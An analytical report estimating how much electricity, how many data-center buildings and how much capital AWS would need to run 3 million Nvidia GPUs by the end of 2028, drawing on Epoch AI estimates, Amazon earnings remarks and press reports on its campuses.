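ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* starts instead from a 400 MW data center. It sets aside about 40 MW for cooling and other needs and 48 MW for ordinary CPUs and storage, and fits 2,154 GB200 racks into the remaining 312 MW. That works out to 2.6 kW of site power per GPU, slightly more than the 2.35 kW used here for the newer Blackwell Ultra. ChinaTalk allows more power for each rack, about 145 kW, and more for CPUs and storage, 15 percent of the power for the GPU racks compared with 10 percent here.

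The highest result comes from a method used by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates the power needed by all the AI chips sold by multiplying each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. Nvidia rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at up to 1.4 kW and a Rubin GPU at up to 2.3 kW, so the chips in the central case add up to 6.0 GW. Multiplied by 2.5, the whole plan would need 15 GW.

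Epoch AI's multiplier averages many kinds of chips and operators, and it is probably too high for these racks at AWS. In a separate analysis of data-center power, Epoch AI used 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and about 1.4 for peak PUE, which multiply to 2.4. The matching figures for Rubin at AWS are 1.37, 1.10 and 1.14, which multiply to 1.7, and more than half of the gap comes from PUE.

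Part of that difference arises because AWS reports an average PUE over the year, while Epoch AI uses the PUE when the site is busiest. For its list of large sites, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). With a PUE of 1.2 and a factor of 1.14 for other computing equipment, the central case rises to 11.2 GW, which may be a better figure for sizing grid connections.

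The rest of the server also takes a smaller share of the power than it used to. In an older dataset, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 1.82, based on Nvidia's H100 server, to cover other server parts, switches and storage. The equivalent multiplier for Rubin, excluding cooling, is about 1.5. Using an older multiplier would therefore overstate the power a new fleet needs, though using the total kilowatts per GPU of older machines would understate it.

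| Estimate | Hardware | kW per GPU, whole site | GPUs per GW | 3 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2025 | Probably Blackwell | 2.0–2.5 | 400,000–500,000 | 6.0–7.5 GW |
| NVIDIA, shared power | Rubin | 2.5 | 400,000 | 7.5 GW |
| ChinaTalk | GB200 | 2.6 | 388,000 | 7.7 GW |
| Central case | Blackwell Ultra and Rubin | 3.4 | 292,000 | 10.3 GW |
| Supermicro | Rubin | 4.3 | 230,000 | 13.0 GW |
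| Epoch AI's 2.5 multiplier | Blackwell Ultra and Rubin | 5.0 | 200,000 | 15.0 GW |

Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of 96 large AI data centers, across all the companies it covers, at 19.6 GW. The AWS plan would need about half as much again.

### Electricity used in a year

A constant load of 10.3 GW would use 90 TWh in a year, but actual use will be lower. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, which gives 54 to 72 TWh for the central case.

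The bottom of that range matches the figure Nvidia's Charlie Boyle gave SiliconANGLE. AWS could be near the top or bottom, because customers who train large models keep their GPUs busy for weeks, while demand for inference rises and falls over the day. AWS should have little trouble keeping its GPUs rented when they are scarce, but customers can leave rented GPUs idle.

| | Capacity | Load factor | Average draw | Electricity in a year |
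|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4 GW | 80–90% (assumed) | 5.9–6.6 GW | 52–58 TWh |
| Central | 10.3 GW | 60–80% | 6.2–8.2 GW | 54–72 TWh |
| High | 14.2 GW | 60–80% | 8.5–11.3 GW | 74–99 TWh |

The low case has a higher load factor because AWS would leave less of its reserved power unused. This case needs 28 percent less capacity than the central case, but its electricity use overlaps with the bottom of the central range.

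### How the need builds up from 2026 to 2028

AWS will not need all 10 GW at once, because it plans to install the GPUs in stages until the end of 2028. It expected to take early delivery of about $5 billion worth of Blackwell Ultra racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion worth a month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which cited internal emails seen by Business Insider. AlgeriaTech's *A Single Rack With More Compute Than Entire Data Centers* quotes industry estimates of more than $5 million per rack. At $5 million each, AWS would receive 1,000 racks in August and 600 a month afterward, or about 245,000 GPUs by the end of December. Running them all would take close to 0.6 GW.

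The price is approximate, and AWS may also receive racks in other ways. But TechSpot reported that AWS was keeping some racks in warehouses because some of its US sites did not yet have enough power to run them. A reasonable guess is that 300,000 of the new GPUs will be in service at the end of 2026, including some that AWS installed before August.

The schedule below starts from that guess. It assumes AWS installs 1 million Rubin GPUs in each of the next two years, and that 800,000 of the Blackwell Ultra GPUs are running by the end of 2027. The other 200,000 start running in early 2028, because GPUs go into use months after delivery. The schedule spreads each year's installations evenly across the year.

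| | GPUs running at year end | Capacity needed at year end | Added in the year | Electricity used in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 million | 0.7 GW | 0.7 GW | about 2 TWh |
| 2027 | 1.8 million | 5.8 GW | 5.1 GW | 17–23 TWh |
| 2028 | 3.0 million | 10.3 GW | 4.4 GW | 42–56 TWh |
| 2029 | 3.0 million | 10.3 GW | None | 54–72 TWh |

In 2027, AWS would have to bring about 430 MW into service every month for these GPUs alone. Their annual electricity use would lag behind capacity, because a GPU installed in December uses very little electricity that year. The first full year with all the GPUs running would be 2029.

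Nvidia's delivery dates imply an even faster build-up. At a steady pace, Nvidia would have delivered about 2.4 million of the 3 million GPUs by the end of 2027. If AWS could switch each one on as it arrived, it would need about 8 GW by then, rather than 5.8 GW. Every 500,000 Rubin GPUs delayed from 2027 into 2028 would shift about 2 GW of that demand into 2028. High-power Rubin Ultra GPUs would add to the load mostly in 2028, so AWS's power needs could stay close to the central case through 2027 and still end up well above it.

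## Does AWS already have enough power capacity planned?

AWS probably has enough power capacity planned until the end of 2027, but with little to spare. The new GPUs should need about 5.8 GW by then, and AWS seems to be planning to add about 14 GW across its whole business in 2026 and 2027. Amazon's own AI chips and ordinary cloud services will use most of the rest. AWS has not published a target for 2028, when the GPUs would need another 4.4 GW.

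### What AWS has published

AWS reports how much power capacity it adds but not its total. On Amazon's earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy said AWS had added more than 3.8 GW in the previous 12 months, more than any other cloud provider. AWS then had twice the power capacity it had in 2022 and expected to double it again by 2027, according to Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* AWS also expected to add at least 1 GW in the last quarter of 2025.

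The figure for all of 2025 was 3.9 GW, according to Amazon's summary of Jassy's next letter to shareholders. In July 2026 Jassy said AWS was still on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. AWS does not appear to have given a newer target in gigawatts, either on the October 2026 earnings call or at re:Invent in December.

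Jassy used "capacity" to mean power, data centers and chips together, so the target already includes the electricity for the new GPUs. It is less clear whether AWS counts the power used for cooling. If AWS counts only computing equipment, the comparable figure for the GPUs at the end of 2027 is 5.1 GW instead of 5.8 GW.

Jassy set the target five months before AWS announced the first million GPUs and last confirmed it four weeks before AWS announced the other 2 million. AWS has not said it raised the target to make room for them, but it may not have needed to. In a podcast interview in October 2026, Jassy said Amazon has to invest in data centers about two years ahead but buys servers only a few months ahead, according to 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). On that timetable, AWS had already committed to most of its 2027 buildings when it announced the GPUs and was mainly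 deciding what to put in them.

### How large is the total?

Jassy's figures imply that AWS had at least 7.8 GW of capacity in 2025. If capacity doubled between 2022 and 2025, AWS added as much in those three years as it had at the start. It added at least 3.9 GW in 2025 alone, so it had at least 3.9 GW in 2022 and at least twice that in 2025. The figures from the October 2025 call give a slightly higher minimum. AWS must have had at least 7.6 GW at that point, and the gigawatt it expected to add by December would bring the total to at least 8.6 GW.

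Both minimums assume that AWS added almost nothing in the earlier years, which is implausible for a growing cloud company. The table shows how the total changes with the pattern of growth. To double its capacity by the end of 2027, AWS has to add as much over 2026 and 2027 as it had in 2025, so the first column of figures also gives the planned addition.

| Growth from 2022 to 2025 | Total in 2025, and addition planned for 2026–2027 | Average addition per year, 2026–2027 | Growth during 2025 |
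|---|---|---|---|
| All of it came in 2025 | 7.8 GW | 3.9 GW | 100% |
| Each year's addition was twice the last | 13.7 GW | 6.8 GW | 40% |
| The total grew by the same percentage each year | 18.9 GW | 9.5 GW | 26% |
| AWS added the same amount each year | 23.4 GW | 11.7 GW | 20% |

The last row is probably too high, since Jassy said AWS was adding capacity faster in 2025. It would also put AWS above the 19.6 GW that Epoch AI counts in 96 large AI data centers belonging to many companies. AWS could in principle be that large, because it also runs many ordinary data centers that Epoch AI doesn't list.

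Sales are a poor guide to the total because capacity could have grown much faster than sales. AI services brought in only about a tenth of AWS's revenue in early 2026, while AI chips probably took most of the power it had just added, so a gigawatt of AI chips seems to bring in less revenue than a gigawatt of ordinary cloud servers. AWS's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 24 percent higher than a year earlier, which would fit the two larger totals best if capacity had grown at the same rate as sales.

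The starting point is also somewhat uncertain. Jassy's comparison with 2025 could refer to October of that year, when he first gave the target, or to the end of the year. Using October would lower the planned addition by about 2 GW.

### An AI accelerator every 14 seconds

In October 2026, Jassy said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). A year has 31.5 million seconds, so at that rate AWS would add 2.25 million accelerators a year, or about 188,000 a month.

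Jassy did not say how many of these were Nvidia GPUs. An accelerator is any chip built to speed up AI work, and would normally include Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. D'Innocenzio (2026) called it an "AI chip" in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

Trainium chips are almost certainly among the 188,000 accelerators a month, and probably make up more than half of them. The internal emails that TechSpot described imply that AWS was due to receive about 72,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in August, well under half of that total, and 43,000 a month after that. And if every accelerator were an Nvidia GPU, AWS would install all 3 million in 16 months, long before the end of 2028.

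This rate also helps narrow down AWS's total capacity. If every accelerator needed as much power as a Blackwell Ultra GPU, adding 2.25 million a year would take 5.3 GW of new capacity a year. The true figure is probably lower, because a Trainium chip most likely uses less power than one of Nvidia's largest GPUs. Ordinary servers would add to it, but even if AWS added 7 GW in 2026, it would need to add more than 16 GW in 2027 to reach the largest total in the table. The 13.7 GW case would take about 7 GW in each year. That is much more plausible now that AWS is moving to Rubin GPUs, which use more power.

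A reasonable estimate of the 2025 total is therefore about 14 GW, though it could be anywhere from 10 to 19 GW. The new GPUs would take about 40 percent of the planned addition by the end of 2027. If AWS could switch them on as fast as Nvidia plans to deliver them, they would need 8 GW by then, or nearly 60 percent of the addition.

### What else will use the new capacity?

Trainium chips are the largest known competing use for the power. OpenAI has committed to about 2 GW of Trainium capacity at AWS, and Anthropic has an agreement for up to 5 GW. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) describes both as multi-year commitments.

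These 7 GW overlap very little with the power needed for the Nvidia GPUs, because they are mainly for Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI also agreed in November 2025 to rent Nvidia GPUs from AWS, but the power for those should be counted in the GPU estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of Trainium's main customers, so adding their 7 GW to a separate estimate for all Trainium chips would count much of the same power twice.

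Amazon says Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models, runs most of its work on Trainium and offers models including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. AWS has not said whether the Trainium chips that run Claude for Bedrock customers count toward Anthropic's 5 GW.

Not all of the 7 GW will arrive by the end of 2027. Anthropic's figure is a maximum. Customers have already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, but in spring 2026 it was still about 18 months from general availability, so AWS can't install much of it before 2028.

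Customers' spending commitments also suggest less than 7 GW. In April 2026, Jassy said customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. OpenAI's commitment is worth over $100 billion. If that pays for 2 GW, $225 billion would pay for about 4.5 GW. This is a rough check because the contracts may differ in length and OpenAI's may cover other services too.

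Ordinary cloud services are growing too. Jassy said revenue from basic computing and storage grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than it had in years, according to the call transcript 鲍 published in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会：加码支出，AI是“此生仅有的机遇”，零售业务被低估*. Part of this growth comes from AI, because AI agents use ordinary CPUs to search databases or test programs. Two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity for Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, and AWS turned them down.

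A rough budget for 2026 and 2027 looks like this:

| Use | Capacity added by the end of 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia GPUs | 5.8 GW | Central case |
| Trainium for OpenAI and Anthropic | 3.5 GW | Half of their commitments, assumed |
| Ordinary cloud services | 2 GW | Assumed |
| **Total** | **11.3 GW** | |

If AWS had 13.7 GW in 2025, its target would cover this and leave 2.4 GW for other Trainium customers, AMD's GPUs and anything else. If it had only the minimum of 8.6 GW, it would be 2.7 GW short. The target is enough only if the 2025 total was above about 11 GW, which is likely but not certain.

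The spare capacity would also disappear easily. If OpenAI and Anthropic took their full 7 GW by the end of 2027, the budget would rise to 14.8 GW, about 1 GW more than AWS plans to add. If the Nvidia GPUs came into service as fast as Nvidia delivers them, the budget would rise to 13.5 GW, almost all of the planned capacity.

New customers could add to the load. In its October 2026 results, Amazon (2026) listed new AWS agreements with Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others, but did not give their size in gigawatts. AWS also intends to start selling Trainium chips to outside companies at the end of 2027, but those chips will presumably run in the buyers' own data centers and use none of AWS's power.

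### Power from retired servers

AWS can also reuse power it already has. Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five to six years and its data centers more than 30. When AWS removes an old server, a new one can use the building's existing grid connection, transformers and cooling. The reused power is not part of the planned addition, because AWS counted it years ago.

Most of the equipment AWS had in 2022 will be six years old by the end of 2028. In the 13.7 GW case, that equipment uses about 6.8 GW of capacity. AWS will have to replace most of it, because customers still need somewhere to run their websites and databases. The replacements free up capacity only to the extent that they use less power for the same work.

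Graviton5, Amazon's newest CPU, is up to 25 percent faster than its predecessor. If it uses the same power, it can do the same work with up to 20 percent less power. A 20 percent saving across all 6.8 GW would free about 1.4 GW, enough for roughly 350,000 Rubin GPUs at full power. Replacing servers that are several generations old could free more.

AWS would struggle to use much of the freed power directly for GPUs, because it would become available a little at a time, across many buildings, and often in rooms built for air-cooled racks. A Rubin rack needs liquid cooling and 227 kW in one place. Jassy expects each data center to serve five or six generations of servers without further investment in the building, but this seems more realistic for ordinary servers than for Rubin racks. The freed power is more likely to help indirectly, by letting ordinary cloud services grow in old buildings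 and leaving more of the new ones for GPUs.

AWS may also keep old hardware running longer than planned, since customers still want it. Jassy said in October 2026 that short-term use of previous-generation Trainium chips was selling for more than in the first half of the year. The order backlog for previous-generation Graviton chips had doubled in a quarter. Retiring old Nvidia GPUs won't free much power soon either. AWS introduced Nvidia's H100 in 2023, so even the first H100s wouldn't reach the end of their expected life until 2028 or 2029.

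### AWS is already short of capacity

Jassy has said repeatedly that AWS can't meet all its demand. In July 2026 he told investors that AWS would not have enough capacity in 2026 and probably not in 2027 either, and called the demand for 2028 "striking". By October AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of the large blocks for 2027 and "a good chunk" of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

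Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* says in its summary of the July call that customers had reserved most of the capacity for both 2027 and 2028. Jassy was more cautious about 2028 in October, and his own wording is a safer guide than the summary.

AWS holds back some capacity from advance sale for Bedrock and for EC2, its service for renting servers by the hour or second. But users discussing Jassy's remarks said they had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers on demand and described similar limits at other cloud companies, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

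Jassy has a reason to stress demand, because investors worry about how much Amazon is spending. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading on the day of the October results. Still, the users' complaints and the reports of GPU racks sitting in warehouses for lack of power suggest the shortage is real.

AWS can be sold out and still have room for the 3 million GPUs, because many of the customers who reserved capacity for 2027 presumably reserved these GPUs. But being sold out leaves AWS with few empty data centers, so if a building or grid connection is late, it will have to leave GPUs in storage or take space from another customer.

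AWS could fill a gap by renting from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Jassy said in October that relying on neoclouds lowers a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing data centers long-term. AWS owns or has long leases on most of its capacity.

### What about 2028?

The published target runs only to the end of 2027, a year before the GPU plan ends. In the central case, AWS still has to find 4.4 GW for GPUs in 2028, or more if many of them are high-power Rubin Ultra chips. Any GPUs delayed from 2027 would add to that total.

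AWS must have its own figure for 2028, because Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters, which covers most or all of that year. AWS also knew of large deals, from hundreds of megawatts to a gigawatt or more, that reached into 2029. By November, customers had made a fair number of bookings for 2029, according to 观点新媒体's *亚马逊CEO：AI算力预订排至2029年 明年资本开支显著增加* (2026).

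Amazon expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which gives a rough idea of how much capacity it might add. Doubling capacity over two years works out to 41 percent a year, so the two forecasts roughly agree for 2027. If capacity also grew by 40 percent in 2028, AWS would add about 11 GW that year if it had doubled from 13.7 GW, or 7 GW if it had doubled from the 8.6 GW minimum. Either would be enough for the GPUs, though they would take almost two-thirds of the 7 GW.

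Sales growth is a weak basis for planning a power supply because sales and capacity don't have to grow together. AWS could raise its prices, or earn a full year's revenue in 2028 from chips it installed late in 2027. Construction schedules will be better evidence. Because the lead time is about two years, AWS has to commit by the end of 2026 to a data center that will open at the end of 2028.

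## What has to be built, and can it be ready in time?

AWS needs the equivalent of 140 to 160 of the large buildings it has been putting up near New Carlisle, Indiana, to house 3 million GPUs. It can probably finish most of them by the end of 2028, but based on its record at recent sites, some will probably be several months late. AWS took roughly 16 to 27 months to open the first buildings at three recent sites. Permits, substations and power lines can take longer.

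### Racks, buildings and campuses

The 3 million GPUs fill about 41,700 racks of 72 GPUs each. In the central case, these racks and their network and storage equipment need 9.0 GW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to 10.3 GW.

Each of the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle can supply about 57 MW of IT power, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. That is enough to run about 380 Blackwell Ultra racks or 230 Rubin racks at full power. The million Blackwell Ultra GPUs would need 36 such buildings and the 2 million Rubin GPUs would need 122, for a total of 158.

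Press reports of AWS's own plans give a slightly lower number. *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the finished campus will have 30 buildings and draw 2.2 GW. If the 2.2 GW includes cooling, each building takes 73 MW, and the GPU plan needs 140 such buildings, or a little under five campuses the size of New Carlisle.

Epoch AI works mostly from satellite images and permits, and says its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A New Carlisle building could therefore supply 41 to 80 MW, so AWS would need between about 110 and 220 buildings.

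AWS would run out of power and cooling long before it ran out of floor space. According to Mitchell, each building is more than 200,000 square feet, so 230 Rubin racks would have at least 870 square feet each.

### New Carlisle, Indiana

New Carlisle is the best-documented AWS campus and, as of November 2026, the largest operating AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. It belongs to Project Rainier, a group of sites that AWS built for the AI company Anthropic. The campus runs on Amazon's Trainium chips rather than Nvidia GPUs, but it is still a good guide to how fast AWS can build.

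| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Months since AWS began clearing land |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 16 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 22 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 25 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 32 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 49 |

Most of these dates are estimates. Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, and adjusts the date if the generators or cooling equipment still look unfinished. AWS confirmed the first stage in October 2025, when its chief executive said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers that number a good match for seven buildings.

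The projected 1,925 MW also agrees with the reported 2.2 GW. Multiplied by AWS's average PUE of 1.14, it comes to 2.19 GW.

Amazon says it had Project Rainier in use less than a year after announcing it, but AWS had already been clearing land for at least eight months before the announcement. Mitchell dates the start of construction to September 2024 and says seven buildings were running within seven months, but it took more than twice as long to get them running if the count starts at the first land clearing.

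Later buildings have taken longer than planned. Construction Review Online (2025) reported in November that AWS aimed to have its existing New Carlisle campuses fully operational by the end of the year. Epoch AI counts only 11 of the first 18 buildings as running by then, and the last two did not start until about October 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that the site would pass 1 GW of total power in January 2026, but Epoch AI's later estimates put this in March.

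### Where else is AWS building?

AWS has two more large AI campuses partly open in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* covers the one in Canton, and its *Amazon Ridgeland* covers the other. Epoch AI estimates that both use Trainium2 and thinks Anthropic may be the user.

The largest new plan with a published power figure is in northern Indiana, where Amazon intends to add 2.4 GW on top of New Carlisle. AWS had not confirmed the exact sites when it announced the plan. It has since broken ground on a 304-acre campus in Wheatfield, in northwest Indiana, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026). This campus may be part of the 2.4 GW.

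For most other campuses, AWS has published a dollar amount or applied for permits but has not given their size in megawatts. Rives and Bennett (2026) describe a $10 billion campus of 21 buildings in Richmond County, North Carolina. Three campuses in northwest Louisiana will cost a combined $18 billion (Haranas, *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, AWS has applied to add 86 diesel generators to the 109 already permitted in Salem Township, and the state opened the application for comment in April 2026 (PA Environment Daily, *DEP Invites Comments On Air Permit For Amazon Data Services*, 2026). On the same day, PA Environment Daily reported an application for 280 gas-fired backup generators in Falls Township.

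Smaller projects include campuses in Frederick, Maryland, and Montgomery County, Missouri. *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (Maryland Department of the Environment, 2026) reports that the state approved the Frederick campus's backup generators. *Amazon Announces Multibillion-Dollar Data Center in Missouri* (Ray, 2026) describes the Montgomery County campus.

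| Campus | IT power or size | Status | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW now, 1,925 MW planned | 18 buildings running, 14 more due March 2028 | Trainium | Epoch AI |
| Canton, Mississippi | 284 MW now, 683 MW planned | 5 buildings running, the rest due March 2028 | Probably Trainium | Epoch AI |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | 228 MW now, 840 MW planned | 4 buildings running, the rest due September 2028 | Probably Trainium | Epoch AI |
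| Northern Indiana, several sites | 2.4 GW of "data center capacity" | Announced November 2025 | Not disclosed | Amazon |
| Wheatfield, Indiana | $7 billion | Construction began November 2026 | Not disclosed | Inside INdiana Business |
| Richmond County, North Carolina | 21 buildings | Work began fall 2025 | Not disclosed | Rives and Bennett |
| Northwest Louisiana, three sites | $18 billion | Announced February and August 2026 | Not disclosed | Haranas |
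| Salem Township, Pennsylvania | 195 generators | 86 of them awaiting a permit in April 2026 | Not disclosed | PA Environment Daily |
| Falls Township, Pennsylvania | 280 gas generators | Awaiting a permit in April 2026 | Not disclosed | PA Environment Daily |
| Frederick, Maryland | Not disclosed | Air permit approved March 2026 | Not disclosed | Maryland Department of the Environment |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | Not disclosed | Announced June 2026 | Not disclosed | Ray |

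The number of backup generators gives a rough idea of the missing sizes. AWS has applied for 911 across its two New Carlisle campuses, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*, or about 28 for each of the 32 buildings that Epoch AI expects. The North Carolina plan has 592 permanent generators for 21 buildings, also about 28 each. If the buildings are the same size, that campus will have about 1.2 GW of IT power. The same ratio would give Salem Township about seven buildings and 400 MW. The ratio may not work for Falls Township, because gas generators can differ in size from diesel ones.

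If building in Louisiana costs as much per gigawatt as in northern Indiana, $18 billion would pay for 2.9 GW. Adding northern Indiana, North Carolina and Salem Township brings the total to about 7 GW of site power on campuses whose chips AWS has not named, compared with the 10.3 GW the GPUs need.

AWS won't finish all 7 GW by the end of 2028 or use all of it for Nvidia GPUs. Amazon said the northern Indiana sites would have the same infrastructure as Project Rainier, which suggests they will hold at least some Trainium chips. AWS must therefore be planning to put a large share of the GPUs elsewhere.

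No public source appears to identify a large AWS campus as the site for the new Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI describes Amazon only as deploying Trainium. AWS rents Nvidia's newest racks to customers, but it may be spreading them across many smaller sites near its existing cloud regions. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites below 100 MW, though a site near that size could hold 25,000 Rubin GPUs.

### Leased and overseas sites

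AWS also uses buildings that other companies develop. The newest Louisiana campus is a partnership with Stack Infrastructure, a Denver company that develops and operates data centers. AWS has not said how much of its capacity is in buildings it leases rather than owns.

A lease can save time if the developer already has land, permits and a grid connection. It does not reduce the power the GPUs need, and AWS still has to install liquid cooling if the developer has not.

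Some of the GPUs may go into customers' data centers. In December 2025, AWS launched AI Factories, a service that installs Nvidia and Trainium systems in a customer's existing data center (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AWS has not said whether any of the 3 million GPUs are for this service. Any that are would reduce how much AWS has to build, but they would need the same amount of power at the customer's site.

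Individual sites outside the United States are poorly documented. The industry directory Baxtel lists an Amazon project in Gregory Hills, on the edge of Sydney, where the developer Greenbox has begun work. It also lists US sites that are missing from the table, including a third campus under construction in Hilliard, Ohio, and 346 acres that Amazon bought in Kline Township, Pennsylvania, in 2025. Baxtel does not list which chips any of these sites will hold.

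### What Nvidia's racks change inside a building

Most AWS data centers cool their servers with air. Fans draw cool air through the servers, and the building blows the warm air out. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, September 2025) described the buildings on AWS's new AI campuses as heavily optimized for air cooling and identical to its cloud data centers of five years earlier. At New Carlisle, Amazon relies mainly on outside air. It says it uses no cooling water there from October to March, and uses it only a few hours a day for the rest of the year.

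An NVL72 rack produces too much heat in too small a space for air alone to cool it. To remove 227 kW with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to push about 12.5 cubic meters of air through the rack every second. Water that warms by the same amount can remove that heat at a flow of 3.6 liters a second.

Nvidia therefore uses direct-to-chip cooling, in which pumps send liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. It designed its first 72-GPU rack, a 120 kW Blackwell system, around this method, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*. In the Rubin generation, liquid cools every chip and network component, and the racks have no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

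Many operators transfer the liquid's heat to a water loop that runs through the whole building, which is difficult to add to a building designed for air cooling. AWS considered the liquid-cooling equipment on the market but decided against it. Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, said it would take up too much floor space, require major changes to the buildings or use far more water, as quoted in TechRadar's *AWS is working on proprietary innovative cooling tech*.

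In July 2025, AWS introduced its own cooling device, the In-Row Heat Exchanger. It stands beside the racks and passes heat from the liquid to the air in the room, and the building's ordinary air system removes it. AWS can therefore install dense Nvidia racks without major renovation, according to *Amazon Web Services unveils custom cooling for Nvidia AI chips* (2025). Amazon says AWS took four months to go from a first sketch of its liquid-cooling system to a prototype, and another 11 months to get the first unit into production. The design lets AWS add liquid cooling only to the data centers that need it.

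AWS's standard building can house GPUs. A 57 MW building gives off the same total heat whether it contains 230 Rubin racks or thousands of ordinary ones, and it has plenty of floor space to spread out the dense racks. AWS could also switch a building from Trainium to Nvidia fairly late in construction.

AWS developed the heat exchanger for the GB200 rack, but a Rubin rack gives off nearly twice as much heat. It is not clear whether AWS cools Rubin racks with the same device or with a water loop. AWS must have a cooling method that works at some sites, because it already rents out Rubin systems.

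AWS also needs heavier conductors and larger circuit breakers for each rack, even if the building's total supply stays the same. At 415 volts, a Rubin rack drawing 227 kW needs about 316 amps on each of its three supply conductors, compared with 188 amps for a 135 kW Blackwell Ultra rack. A typical 200-amp supply to a US house can deliver at most 48 kW, so one Rubin rack draws nearly as much power as five such supplies can deliver.

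An NVL72 rack also puts roughly 1.4 metric tons on less than a square meter of floor. A ground-level concrete slab can usually carry that, but engineers have to check the load on a raised or upper floor and sometimes add supports. This is more likely to matter in older or leased buildings.

### Cost per gigawatt

The buildings cost much less than the chips inside them. AWS announced an $11 billion investment at New Carlisle, or $5 billion per gigawatt if that covers all 2.2 GW. It expects to spend $15 billion on 2.4 GW in northern Indiana, or $6.3 billion per gigawatt.

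These amounts almost certainly leave out the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle's first 18 buildings at $39.3 billion, more than three times what AWS announced for the campus.

| | Cost per GW of site power | Cost for 10.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, at AWS's announced costs | $5–6.3 billion | $52–64 billion |
| GPU racks, at $5 million each | $20 billion | $208 billion |
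| Buildings and GPU racks | $25–27 billion | $260–272 billion |
| Epoch AI's figure for Amazon's Trainium sites | $33 billion | about $340 billion |

The $5 million price per rack is the rough estimate used earlier for AWS's deliveries, and it is probably too low for Rubin. Each extra $1 million per Rubin rack would add $28 billion. Epoch AI's figure also has a weakness. It works out to the same cost per megawatt at all three Amazon campuses, so it looks like a general rule rather than an estimate for each site.

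Other companies may pay more for their buildings. *Gigawatt site inventory*, an unsigned online list, gives reported costs of $12 billion for the buildings at OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, and $40 billion for the site's Nvidia GPUs. At the same building cost per gigawatt ($10 billion), AWS's buildings would cost $103 billion, still less than its GPUs.

Amazon can afford the GPU plan, but it would take roughly half to three-fifths of the company's capital spending at the 2026 level, and less if the budget grows. The plan would cost $260 billion to $340 billion over the two and a half years to the end of 2028, or $104 billion to $136 billion a year. Amazon expects company-wide capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more in 2027", as Millward reported.

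Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because memory had become more expensive, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026), so the extra $20 billion does not pay for more capacity. Free cash flow, the money left after investment, had fallen to minus $7.6 billion from plus $18.2 billion a year earlier, but AWS had a $496 billion backlog of customer agreements. Fierce Network reported that Jassy told investors cash flow would suffer until the new data centers opened, because AWS has to build so many at once before it can earn anything from them.

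### How quickly can AWS build?

Epoch AI estimates that the first buildings took 16 months from the start of land clearing at New Carlisle, almost 21 months at Canton and 27 months at Ridgeland. All three are within the range that GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives for the largest AI sites, just over one year to about 3.6 years.

At these speeds, AWS had to start clearing land between September 2025 and August 2026 to use a building in December 2027. Any new site that will help in 2027 must therefore be under construction already. For December 2028, the latest start date falls between September 2026 and August 2027, so AWS still has some time.

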